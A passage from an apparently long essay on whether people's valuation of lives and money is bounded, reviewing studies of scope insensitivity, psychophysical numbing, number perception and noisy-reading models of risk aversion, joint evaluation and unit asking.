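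Finally, people may struggle to judge a number they see alone. Few people know whether 2,000 is a large or small number of ducks to lose to oil ponds in a year, and both 2,000 and 200,000 may just seem like "a lot". The percentages in the bird study didn't help much, because "much less than 1%" and "less than 1%" sound almost the same. Kevin Boyle, one of the bird study's researchers, later pointed out that shoppers can compare alternatives, while people in his survey saw only one. Carson reports that when the same person values several amounts, the answers almost always rise with the amount. If people can't judge a number without another to compare it with, a flat response doesn't show how much they would value the extra birds if they understood the difference.

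## How do people value large numbers of human lives?

People find a death toll as hard to judge without a comparison as a number of birds. Psychologists who study death tolls have mostly asked people how grave a disaster is or which rescue they would support, rather than what they would pay. The answers are still relevant to whether the value of saving lives has an upper limit. Preventing a disaster can't be worth more than the harm it would have done, so if harm stopped growing beyond a certain number of deaths, the value of preventing deaths would stop growing too.

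### Nine times the deaths

In the 1990s Summers, Slovic and two colleagues asked people to judge the scale of wars from their death tolls. According to *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), a war that killed nine times as many people as another seemed only about three times as great. This ratio fits a square-root function, which has no upper bound, like Cramér's square-root utility for money.

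Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also report an exponent of 0.32 for the fitted curve. With that exponent, nine times as many deaths would seem about twice as bad, not three times as bad. The two figures are inconsistent, but harm is unbounded under either.

When the researchers described the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, so judgments were almost proportional to the numbers. It is hard to believe that people care more about the dead when they read a daily rate, so at least one of the two curves must describe how people handle the figures rather than how much they value the lives.

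### The same rescue in a larger tragedy

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then tested their prediction that people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. They called this effect psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli.

In their first study, 54 students compared government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with the same transport and employment programmes, not with each other. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive scores favoured the refugee programme, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. At the end, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all had just said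 that both programmes would save the same number.

In the second study, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large ones 59 per cent. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues left out the 17 per cent who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp. They also considered whether students preferred small camps because they feared riots or infection in large, desperate ones. Those dangers should have been greatest in large camps with very little clean water, but the preference for small camps was no stronger when clean water was that scarce.

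The wording may explain part of the result. Students were asked about the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp", and were told that it would meet an extra 45 per cent of a small camp's need for water but only 2 per cent of a large camp's. A student could reasonably call the first a greater benefit to the camp without thinking that its refugees matter more. The wording less easily explains the decisions about whether to send the plane.

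The third study comes closest to measuring a curve. In it, 165 students, acting as the head of a charity, said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. Sixty-five per cent of them gave a higher number when the disease killed more people.

| Deaths from the disease each year | Median number of lives the treatment must save | Implied price per life |
|---|---|---|
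| 15,000 | 9,000 | $1,111 |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | $167 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | $100 |

Taken literally, these answers imply that people valued the two rescues equally, because each is the smallest rescue they thought deserved the same grant. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, instead interprets them as showing that people valued saving 9,000 lives from the small disease more than saving over ten times as many from the large one.

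The three medians fit an unbounded curve. If the harm of a disease is the fourth root of the number of people it kills, then cutting deaths from 15,000 to 6,000 reduces the harm by 2.3 units, cutting them from 160,000 to 100,000 reduces it by 2.2, and cutting them from 290,000 to 190,000 reduces it by 2.3. So people who demand 11 times as many lives from the larger programme may still have unbounded values.

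Some students seem to have thought in proportions instead. About 10 per cent required the treatment to save the same share of victims whatever the disease. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the limit applies to each tragedy separately. A person who cared only about shares would value preventing a disaster that kills ten people as much as preventing one that kills ten million.

Another 28 per cent of the students asked for the same number of lives whatever the size of the disease, with a median of only 100. When the questionnaire then listed three treatments together, with the deaths each would prevent, most students ranked them by the number of lives saved and only about 16 per cent by the proportion.

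### Five possible curves

Slovic describes two ways people ought to value lives. If all lives matter equally, value rises in proportion to their number. If deaths threaten the survival of a whole people or species, each further life may be worth more than the last. In practice, he argues, people either respond less and less to each extra life or care less overall as the number grows. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) gives formulas for these four cases. The table shows simplified versions and adds a fifth curve that levels off. It sets the harm of 1,000 deaths at 1 unit.

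| Curve | Formula for N deaths | Harm of a million deaths | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | N | 1,000 | none |
| Accelerating | N^1.2 | about 4,000 | none |
| Diminishing | √N | 32 | none |
| Levelling off | N / (N + 1,000) | 2 | 2 |
| Falling | 1/√N | 0.03 | 32, at one death |

Slovic writes that people are unlikely to feel more concern for six children than for five, and that our emotions approach a limit, as the eye's response does in bright light. This describes a curve that levels off, but he uses the value function of prospect theory, which researchers, including Dickert and colleagues, usually write as a power function with no ceiling. His evidence of numbing therefore doesn't show whether the curve is bounded.

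If the falling curve measured value, a disaster would get less bad with every extra victim, which is absurd. In a small study by Dickert and colleagues, 41 people in Vienna considered how a charity should divide money in a hungry village. None chose a plan that gave less in total as more people needed food, and most chose one that gave in proportion to need. When the same people then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and 105 of 247, about two-thirds chose to feed the 102. The options differed by only three lives, so this is weak evidence about large numbers, but it shows that people can endorse one curve and act on another.

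### When more victims bring less help

The falling curve comes from studies of sympathy and donations. Slovic describes an Israeli experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who showed some people a photograph of eight children with cancer and others a photograph of one of them. The total needed was $300,000 whether the photograph showed one child or eight, but people gave much more for a single child than for the group. Slovic and colleagues have since reported that compassion can start to fall with the second child, an effect known as compassion fade.

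A related finding, the identified-victim effect, is that people help a particular person they can picture more readily than they help anonymous victims in a statistic. Dickert and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small and others in which people gave less to a named victim when they also read statistics about the wider crisis. Telling people about this effect made them give less to the named victim, but not more to the anonymous ones.

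The evidence for the identified-victim effect is much weaker than its fame suggests. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled earlier experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated one of Small's experiments with about 1,000 people and found no sign of the effect. These experiments mostly compare help for an identified person with help for victims described by statistics, so they are only indirect evidence about whether help falls as the number of identified victims rises from one to eight.

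Even if donations do fall, they depend on more than how much donors value lives. A donor may think her $20 will change one child's life but make no difference to a crowd. Dickert and colleagues report evidence that donors care about making a difference, and that hearing about people they can't help discourages them from helping those they can. Saving a life may also cost less in a large programme, since a well costs much the same whether it serves 50 people or 500.

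Donations after real disasters are also hard to interpret. In 2010 the earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and attracted more than $3 billion in aid, while floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and attracted $2.2 billion. That is about $1,000 per person in Haiti and $110 in Pakistan. One reason may be that the earthquake killed far more people. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that donations after natural disasters depend on the number of people killed but not on the number of survivors, the people the money can help. Donors may treat the death toll as a sign of how serious the disaster is.

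Slovic also points to the world's inaction during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. Governments had political and military reasons for staying out, so their inaction is weak evidence about how they valued the victims. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, he argued that because moral feelings fail when the numbers are large, people should also rely on moral argument and international law. This advice makes sense only if people hold values that their feelings don't express. If a person's sympathy fades beyond five victims but she supports a treaty to protect millions, her sympathy isn't a good measure of her utility.

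### Ranking a death toll among others

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed a different explanation of why people respond less to each additional death. Olivola writes in British Academy Review (2010) that a person who hears of a disaster compares its death toll with the tolls of other deadly events they recall from the news or conversation, rather than judging it on a fixed scale. How shocking the toll seems depends on the proportion of those tolls it exceeds.

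Small disasters are much more common than large ones. Their frequency roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes events rarer by the same factor. Suppose a fraction 1/√N of the events someone remembers killed more than N people. A toll of 10 then exceeds 68 per cent of remembered tolls, and a toll of 20 exceeds 78 per cent. A toll of 1,000 exceeds 96.84 per cent and a toll of 1,010 exceeds 96.85 per cent, so ten more deaths change the ranking of a large toll much less than that of a small one.

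The account also predicts that people who have heard about many large disasters will distinguish better between large tolls. Suppose that in another country the fraction of remembered tolls above N is 1/N^0.25, so large disasters are more common. A toll of 1,000 exceeds 82 per cent of remembered tolls there and a toll of 100,000 exceeds 94 per cent, compared with 97 and 99.7 per cent in the first country. A toll of 1,000 is therefore more shocking in the first country, but the increase from 1,000 to 100,000 matters more in the second.

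Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. As they had predicted, sensitivity to additional deaths diminished more as death tolls rose in Japan and the United States, which have fewer large disasters, than in India and Indonesia. Countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers' experiment provides better evidence. Changing which deadly events people saw changed their willingness to gamble with lives.

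If they are right, the harm people perceive has a ceiling, because it depends only on rank. The curve 1 − 1/√N has the same shape as isoelastic utility with η = 1.5. But the ceiling depends on the death tolls people have heard about, just as the ceilings of the students in Rotterdam moved when the prizes changed. A person who reads a history of the world wars would find a toll of 10,000 less extreme than before, without having changed her mind about the value of a life. Olivola concludes that the value people place on lives doesn't come from a stable function. If so, the judgments can't show whether such a function is bounded.

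Ranking can't easily explain the judgments about wars, though. Most wars' death tolls would exceed well over a third of the tolls a person remembers from ordinary disasters. The rank of such a toll can't triple, because no toll can exceed more than all of them, so a war with nine times as many deaths could not seem three times as great. People may compare wars only with other wars, or they may use a separate scale when they judge how many times greater one war is than another.

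### Gambling with lives

Gambles could in principle give better evidence than ratings, as they do for money. Most experiments with gambles over lives follow a problem that Kahneman and Tversky devised. A disease threatens a group of people. Plan A will certainly save a third of them, and Plan B has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, so both plans save the same number on average.

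*Is human life worth peanuts?* (Shimizu and Udagawa, 2018) collects results from X. T. Wang and his colleagues, who varied the size of the group. The table gives the share of people who chose the gamble. Some people read how many each plan would save, and others read how many would die. Each figure comes from 40 to 50 people, and the last row is from a separate study.

| People at risk | Gamble, described as lives saved | Gamble, described as deaths |
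|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 70% |
| 60 | 68% | 65% |
| 600 | 40% | 68% |
| 6,000 | 41% | 61% |
| 6 billion | 36% | 66% |

If the value of saving lives follows a power function, the size of the group shouldn't affect the choice, just as the scale of the prizes shouldn't have affected choices in Holt and Laury's experiment. The fall from 68 to 40 per cent between 60 and 600 people doesn't fit a power function. It resembles people's caution over large cash prizes, and we would expect it if the value of lives saved were levelling off.

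But the caution hardly grows after that, even though 6 billion is ten million times 600. Suppose value stopped rising at a million lives. Plan A, which would save 2 billion people, would then provide all the possible value, while Plan B would have only a one-in-three chance of doing so. Nearly everyone should then choose Plan A, yet 36 per cent chose Plan B when the whole population of the world was at stake. This is only weak evidence against a low ceiling, because people may not have taken the scenario seriously.

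The last column of the table shows a more serious problem for any estimate of the curve. When 600 or more lives are at stake, most people choose the safe plan if the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble if they are described as deaths, even though the plans are identical. No utility function over the number of survivors can produce both answers. Prospect theory explains the difference as a change of reference point. If people start from everyone dying, each additional life saved matters less than the last, so they take the sure rescue. If they start from everyone living, each additional death matters less than the last, so they gamble for a chance of no deaths.

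Shimizu and Udagawa doubted that the shape of a value function explains why people gamble more readily when few lives are at stake. People also gamble more readily over trivial sums of money, which economists call the peanuts effect, but six lives are not trivial. Shimizu and Udagawa asked 1,049 people in Japan about six strangers, six friends, a family of six or 600 strangers. In the version about lives saved, 42 per cent gambled for the family, 39 per cent for the friends, 37 per cent for the six strangers and 28 per cent for the 600. The difference between the family and the six strangers was statistically significant when both versions were analysed together, but the difference between friends and strangers was not.

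People took more risk for those they cared about more, the opposite of the peanuts effect. Choosing the sure plan for a family of six means accepting that four of them will die, and many people may refuse to do that whatever the odds. This attachment would fade as the group grew, so choices would become more cautious even if people valued each life equally at every group size.

### Is the number of deaths enough?

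All these studies vary the number of deaths to find the curve that relates it to harm. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff questioned that approach in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). Risk analysts had proposed that the social cost of an accident rises as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. Many thought α should be above 1, which makes one large accident worse than many small ones that kill the same total number of people. With α at 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as about 250 accidents that each kill one.

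People's reactions give this view some support. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic note in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that people are more sensitive to rare events that kill many people at once than to frequent events that kill as many over a longer period. Numbing would have the opposite effect, making 100 deaths in one accident seem less bad than 100 separate deaths.

Slovic and his colleagues argued that no function of N could be justified, whether α is above or below 1, partly because accidents also give people information about future risks. An accident that kills two people at a new kind of reactor might alarm a whole country because it suggests that engineers don't understand the reactor, while a coach crash that kills 30 may reveal nothing new about coaches. If people judge the reactor accident worse, a plot of judged harm against deaths for the two accidents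 will slope downward, even though nobody thinks that extra deaths make an accident better.

The argument weakens the evidence from real disasters more than the evidence from experiments, where the researcher can hold everything but the number constant. But participants may still infer other things from the number. They may think a disease that kills 290,000 people a year is harder to cure than one that kills 15,000, or take more deaths in a war as a sign of greater cruelty or a more dangerous enemy.

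### Near-extinction and extinction

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and, even more importantly, prevent all the lives that would have followed, whereas survivors of a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity could rebuild. Some philosophers therefore think extinction is uniquely bad, meaning that going from near-extinction to extinction is worse than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction.

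Someone who counts only deaths would disagree. If harm is proportional to deaths, going from 80 to 100 per cent dead adds a quarter as much harm as the first 80 per cent. If harm grows as the square root of deaths, it adds about an eighth as much. The last 20 per cent could add more harm than the first 80 only if harm grew faster than the cube of the number of deaths.

In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people about human extinction, including members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but in general didn't find it uniquely bad. We would expect this result whether people's values were proportional to the number of lives, showed diminishing sensitivity or had a ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

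Schubert and colleagues found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when the question prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering. People also found extinction uniquely bad when it would mean losing a utopian future.

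People's first answers may therefore leave out most of the lives at stake, and people give those lives more weight once a question draws attention to them. It is hard to argue that people who gave the utopian answer have a low ceiling, reached before 80 per cent of humanity has died, because they saw a larger loss still to come. They could still have a higher ceiling. To find one, researchers would have to ask what risk of extinction people would accept to get a larger future instead of a smaller one, such as a good future for a thousand trillion people instead of an equally good one for a trillion.

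## Does the mind compress large numbers?

To choose between a future with a trillion people and one with a thousand trillion, people have to grasp how much those numbers differ. Psychologists have found evidence that the mind represents quantities on a compressed scale, called the mental number line, where 10 and 100 are about as far apart as 100 and 1,000. A person could therefore value every dollar or life equally and still respond weakly to large numbers, because the numbers seem smaller to her than they are.

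### Comparing numbers

When people see two clouds of dots too briefly to count, they can usually say which has more. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reviews experiments in which the difference people need to answer correctly grows roughly in proportion to the numbers. Telling 100 dots from 110 is therefore about as hard as telling 10 from 11. Psychologists call this Weber's law, and it also describes many judgments of physical quantities.

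Written numerals seem to call up the same rough sense of size. People take longer to say which of two numerals is larger when they are close together on a compressed scale, so comparing 8 and 9 takes longer than comparing 1 and 2. Stanislas Dehaene and a colleague asked people to estimate the prices of products, and the spread of the estimates grew in proportion to the price, even though people had seen the prices as exact figures.

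A logarithmic scale with constant error would produce these results, because the logarithms of 10 and 11 are as far apart as those of 100 and 110. A linear scale whose error grows in proportion to the number would produce them too, because the gap between 100 and 110 is ten times as wide as the gap between 10 and 11, but the error is also ten times as large. Researchers therefore needed a task that shows the spacing of the scale more directly.

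### Placing numbers on a line

The usual task is to mark where a number belongs on a line with labelled ends. Western kindergarteners who see a line from 0 to 100 may put 10 near the middle. Between first and fourth grade, they start to space numbers evenly. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) gave a similar task to 33 adults and children from the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. The line ran from one dot to ten, and participants placed numbers given as dots, tones or spoken words. On average, they put 3 or 4 in the middle, close to the logarithmic midpoint of √10 (about 3.2), rather than 5 or 6.

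Schooling and format both changed how people spaced numbers. American adults spaced numerals evenly, but not tones or clouds of 10 to 100 dots. The best-educated Mundurucu spaced Portuguese number words evenly but still compressed dots and the number words of their own language.

Cantlon and three colleagues objected that the Mundurucu might have a linear scale with growing error. On their account, people place a number by how similar it is to each end. The number 3 is about three times as large as 1 and about a third as large as 10, so it goes in the middle. In their *Response to Comment on “Log or Linear?”* (2009), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues answered that this doesn't explain why the same people would judge similarity when they hear a Mundurucu word and distance when they hear a Portuguese one. They also proposed testing whether people's errors are symmetrical on a log scale, as they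 should be if the scale is logarithmic with constant error. On an ordinary scale, the overestimates should then stretch further than the underestimates. They reported that all the behavioural and brain studies of this kind up to 2009 favoured the logarithm.

Another objection is that people may treat the task as a problem of proportions, judging a number's position relative to the two ends of the line and perhaps the middle. *The Use of Local and Global Ordering Strategies in Number Line Estimation* reports that, from first or second grade onwards, curves derived from this strategy usually fit children's answers better than straight lines or logarithms. *Unbounding the mental number line* found signs of the strategy in adults when the line had a marked end, but not when it had none. Placing numbers along a line may also be less natural than it seems, because Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea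 put numbers only at the two ends, as *More linear than log?* notes.

These objections make the task poor evidence for a logarithm in particular. They do much less to weaken the idea that errors grow with the size of the number, which the comparison experiments also support and which matters most for gambles.

### Thousands, millions and billions

Educated adults place small numerals accurately on a number line, but many misplace numbers as large as those in budgets and death tolls. *Estimating Large Numbers* (Landy, Silbert and Goldin, 2013) found that about half of American adults placed such numbers in proportion to their size. Nearly all the others put 1 million roughly halfway between 1 thousand and 1 billion, as if thousand, million, billion and trillion were evenly spaced, although it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. Within each half, they placed numbers in proportion to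 their size.

Someone who uses this method puts 500,000 a quarter of the way along the line and 500 million three-quarters of the way, so a number a thousand times as large looks three times as large. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about 35 per cent of people used this method and that they treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. They would still place 20 million and 980 million far apart.

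If people judged death tolls this way, perceived harm would still have no ceiling, because each new number word adds another step of the same length. But harm would seem to rise quickly up to a billion deaths and then hardly at all between 1 and 2 billion. Few people could think that lives lose most of their value just above a billion, so a bend there in their judgments would be good evidence that the curve comes from the number words.

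### From the number to its value

In *Assessing “Economic Value”*, Schley and Peters (2014) asked whether people value $100 at less than two and a half times $40 because 100 seems less than two and a half times 40. In three studies, how people mapped written numbers onto mental magnitudes predicted how they valued sums of money, both for certain and in gambles. These mappings also statistically accounted for the link between people's skill with numbers and their valuations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Value of a Dollar?*, Schley and Peters think inexact mappings are good enough for most decisions but may be inadequate for some complex ones.

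This is evidence that part of the curvature economists attribute to falling marginal utility comes from how people read numbers. But people who map numbers accurately may also be better educated or more careful, and may work out a gamble's average payoff.

### A noisy reading of a payoff

Khaw and colleagues used a four-step model to work out how much caution an imprecise sense of number would produce in a person who values every dollar equally.

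1. The person sees a payoff X, and her mind registers a reading r on a logarithmic scale. The reading is right on average, but it varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of ν.
2. She already has some idea of what payoffs to expect. The logarithms of the payoffs she expects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is her prior.
3. She combines the two. Her estimate of the logarithm of the payoff is (1 − β)μ + βr, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²). The noisier the reading, the smaller β is and the closer her estimate stays to what she expected.
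4. She chooses whichever option has the higher expected payoff according to her estimates.

Suppose she expects payoffs of around $20, with σ = 0.6, which means that about two-thirds of them lie between $11 and $36. If ν = 0.3, her reading of a payoff is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.35, and β is 0.36/0.45, or 0.8. Now offer her $20 for sure or an even chance of $40. Her typical estimate of the $20 is correct, because that is the amount she expects. Her typical estimate of the $40 is 20 × 2^0.8, or about $35. Half of $35 is less than $20, so she usually takes the sure sum, although both options are worth the same on average and she has no dislike of risk. (Strictly, both estimates should be about 4 per cent higher, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

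In general, she is equally likely to take either option when the prize is (1/p)^(1/β) times the sure sum, where p is the chance of winning. This multiple is more than the fair ratio, 1/p, unless her reading is perfect or she has no idea what to expect. The table shows how her choices depend on the noise.

| Noise (ν) | β | Prize needed to match a sure $20 at even odds | How often she gambles when the prize is $40 | η a researcher would infer |
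|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.94 | $42 | 42% | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | $48 | 34% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | $80 | 21% | 0.50 |

The last column is the η that fits her choices if we assume isoelastic utility over the prize alone. It equals 1 − β and reflects only how imprecisely she perceives numbers. It stays the same when all the sums are ten times smaller, so the model explains why people refuse small favourable bets without the absurd consequences of Rabin's theorem.

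Since β is always above zero, the inferred η is always below 1, so noise of this kind can make utility look curved but never bounded. That result depends on the shape of the prior. If a person is sure that nobody will offer her more than $100, her estimate will never exceed $100, however large the reading, and her choices will look like those of someone whose utility is bounded. The apparent ceiling would depend on what she expects, which could be why the Rotterdam students' apparent ceiling changed with the prizes.

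### Testing the model

To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a larger one. They used awkward figures so that students would judge the amounts instead of calculating, and repeated each choice to see how often students changed their minds. As the model predicts, the probability of gambling depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum. For 19 of the 20 students, a single curve for all the sure sums fit the data better than a separate curve for each sum.

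Isoelastic utility over the prize predicts the same thing, so this result alone can't show whether perception or value explains it. The model of noisy readings fit better than isoelastic utility with random errors, even though both have two adjustable parameters. But the students gambled less at the highest stakes than the noisy-readings model predicts. Khaw and colleagues suggest that the students may have thought payoffs above $50 especially unlikely, but they also accept that falling marginal utility should matter when gambles are large enough.

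A stronger test uses the fact that ν determines both how random and how cautious a person's choices are. In *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, Garcia (2019) predicted that people who make more errors in a pure number task should be more averse to risk. Khaw and colleagues report that Garcia's team found this correlation, and that people whose choices were more random also tended to be more cautious. Barretto-García and colleagues later found more risk aversion in people with noisier number signals in the parietal cortex, a brain region that responds to quantity.

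Correlations across people could still have another cause, such as differences in effort. Experimenters can better test the role of perception by changing how accurately the same people perceive the numbers while keeping the amounts of money the same. If caution comes from perception, it should change with training, number format and context, even though these should not change the value of $20.

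Context affects both how precisely people perceive numbers and how they choose. Khaw and colleagues describe an experiment by Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin in which people's choices became less random when the payoffs varied over a narrower range. People could also tell closer numbers apart when the range was narrow. The simple model, in which ν is fixed, doesn't predict this, but an extended version does. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) give a reason in *Endogenous Precision of the Number Sense*. A brain that uses limited resources efficiently should represent numbers with a precision that depends on the context. Gerhardt and colleagues found that people became more cautious when they had to keep something else in mind.

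De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, changed only the order of the options. Thirty people chose between a sure sum of 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55 per cent chance of a larger one. The sums appeared one after the other as clouds of coins, so people had to remember the first while they looked at the second. This should make their estimate of the first sum noisier and pull it closer to the amount they expect.

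A fair prize was 1.82 times the sure sum. When the gamble came first and the stakes were smallest, people accepted a prize of about 1.7 times the sure sum, which suggests that they overestimated small prizes. At the largest stakes they demanded about 2.7 times, as if they underestimated large ones. The margin of error on the 1.7 figure includes 1.82, so people may not have been seeking risk at the smallest stakes. But the order of the options made a clear difference at every stake. No utility function for money can explain the effect of order, because order doesn't change what anyone can win.

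Brain scans during the same task supported this finding. When the parietal signal for the first amount was less precise, people's choices were less consistent and further from risk-neutral. The effect on risk neutrality was small. The winning probability at which people's choices would have been risk-neutral differed from the true 55 per cent by 18.5 percentage points when the signal was less precise and by 16.7 points when it was more precise.

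The order also mattered to 58 other people who saw the sums as ordinary numerals, and it mattered more at higher stakes. But only ten clearly had noisier readings of the first sum, and memory can't explain the five who clearly had noisier readings of the second. The model is also flexible, with six adjustable numbers for each person, including separate expectations for safe and risky sums. De Hollander and colleagues say their results don't rule out a role for how much people value the money.

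Another way to separate perception from value is to ask people to judge the same numbers without valuing them. In *How Basic Cognition Influences Experience-Based Economic Valuation*, people saw streams of numbers and either said what a payment drawn from the stream was worth to them or estimated the stream's average. Valuations were below the true average, and lower still when the numbers varied more. Estimates of the average showed a similar but weaker pattern. Misperceiving the numbers therefore seems to explain part of the apparent caution, and the rest may be real dislike of risk.

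There is less evidence on training. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, found that practice at approximate arithmetic made people's judgments of risk more consistent. It would be more informative to know whether such practice also lowers the η that researchers infer from the same people's gambles. For lives, the best evidence that format matters is still the effect of stating war deaths as a daily rate.

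### Where noise is not enough

The experiments that separate perception from value all use sums of tens of dollars. Nobody has run them with millions, where a ceiling on utility would show. A compressed sense of number also can't explain why wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income in Killingsworth's data, because his subjects reported how they felt without judging any sum of money.

Noise cannot easily explain the bird study either, in which payments rose by only 10 per cent when the number of birds saved rose 100-fold. For noise to produce that response, β would have to be about 0.02, so ν would have to be seven times σ. If people expected the number of birds to vary by a typical factor of 2.7 (σ = 1), their reading of any number would typically be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. By the same formula, someone who made errors that large and saw 2,000 and 200,000 side by side would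 pick the larger only about two times in three. The shoppers in Atlanta could surely tell which number was larger, so the difficulty of judging a number seen alone is a more likely explanation.

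## Do these judgments survive comparison and reflection?

Each shopper in the bird study saw only one number of birds, so none had to justify offering $80 to save 2,000 birds but only $88 to save 200,000. If a shopper saw both programmes and still thought the larger one worth only $8 more, that would be good evidence that the value she places on saving birds levels off. If she immediately changed her answer, we would learn little about her values from the similar offers in the study. Likewise, refusing a gamble is better evidence about a person's utility if she stands by the refusal after seeing that it conflicts with her other choices.

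### Judging options side by side

Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which they judge two or more together. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

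Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The number of entries therefore mattered only when people had another number to compare it with. Comparison can also make the number of lives matter again, as it did for most students in the medical grant study once they saw three treatments listed together.

A ranking can't show whether value has a ceiling, because bounded value can also keep rising. Prices are more informative. In Hsee's experiment, people priced a dictionary with twice as many entries about 40 per cent higher, despite its torn cover.

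Comparison doesn't always produce a single answer either. Many students in the refugee study still preferred to save lives in the smaller camp when they compared the two directly. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews two experiments on choices between a safe and a risky rescue plan. Some people read about lives saved, some about lives lost and some about both. Among those who read both, the share who chose the risky plan lay between the shares in the other two groups. Neither experiment recorded how the same person chose under each description, so this intermediate share could include people who settled firmly on opposite answers.

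### Asking about one person first

Charities can prompt a comparison without showing donors two programmes. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) asked donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. Asking the first question raised donations to the group in both real fundraising and imagined scenarios. Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that donors at first ignore the number of people in need, but then want their second answer to be consistent with their first.

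The largest increase came from 101 wealthy business students who could donate anonymously to support the research of 70 doctoral students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, unit asking raised their donations by more than 500 per cent, or at least six-fold. If the business students who were not asked a prior question gave about what they would have given to one doctoral student, giving six times as much for 70 implies an elasticity of about 0.4. That is far less than proportional but consistent with unbounded value.

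In 2013 the research blog Data Colada reported two replications of another of the experiments, in which people could help either one child or 20. Unit asking again raised donations, but by only 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original. In the original, separate groups offered about as much for one child ($15) as for 20 ($18), whereas in both replications people offered significantly more for 20. The new samples therefore showed less of the insensitivity that unit asking was supposed to correct.

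A larger donation also doesn't show that donors have become sensitive to numbers. Suppose donors offer $18 for a group of any size, and asking about one child first raises the offer to $40 for any size. The donors give more but still ignore how many children there are. To detect sensitivity, researchers have to vary the number of children and check whether unit asking makes offers rise faster with group size.

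Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, looked for scope sensitivity using unit asking, which they extended to a series of donation questions. They described their search as "an unsuccessful quest". Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023), in *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, asked 3,442 people to imagine they were policymakers allocating help to local aid projects. In the first two of three studies, people who first considered a single unit were less motivated to help the whole group than people who considered only the group.

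These results make it hard to treat the second answer as the donor's true valuation. If donors valued each child and had overlooked the number, their offers should rise steadily with the number of children once their attention was drawn to one child. A one-off increase fits better with people adjusting their second answer to look reasonable next to the first, though they may instead have reached the limit of what they set aside for charity.

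### Reconsidering retirement choices

For money, researchers have gone further and shown people the contradictions between their own choices. Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical investment choices that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. In one version, a student could choose at 35 between a safe investment that would provide $100,000 a year and a risky one that was equally likely to do well or badly by the time she was 50. She would then choose again. If the risky investment had done well, she could take a sure $150,000 a year or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it had done badly, she could take a sure $72,000 or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

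The researchers gave students the same choices in seven formats, such as a decision tree, a two-stage lottery and a simple list of final probabilities. Under expected utility, a student should choose the same way each time. When she didn't, the researchers showed her both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could change either choice, swap both or keep both. The researchers also showed her pairs of choices that already agreed, to measure how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it.

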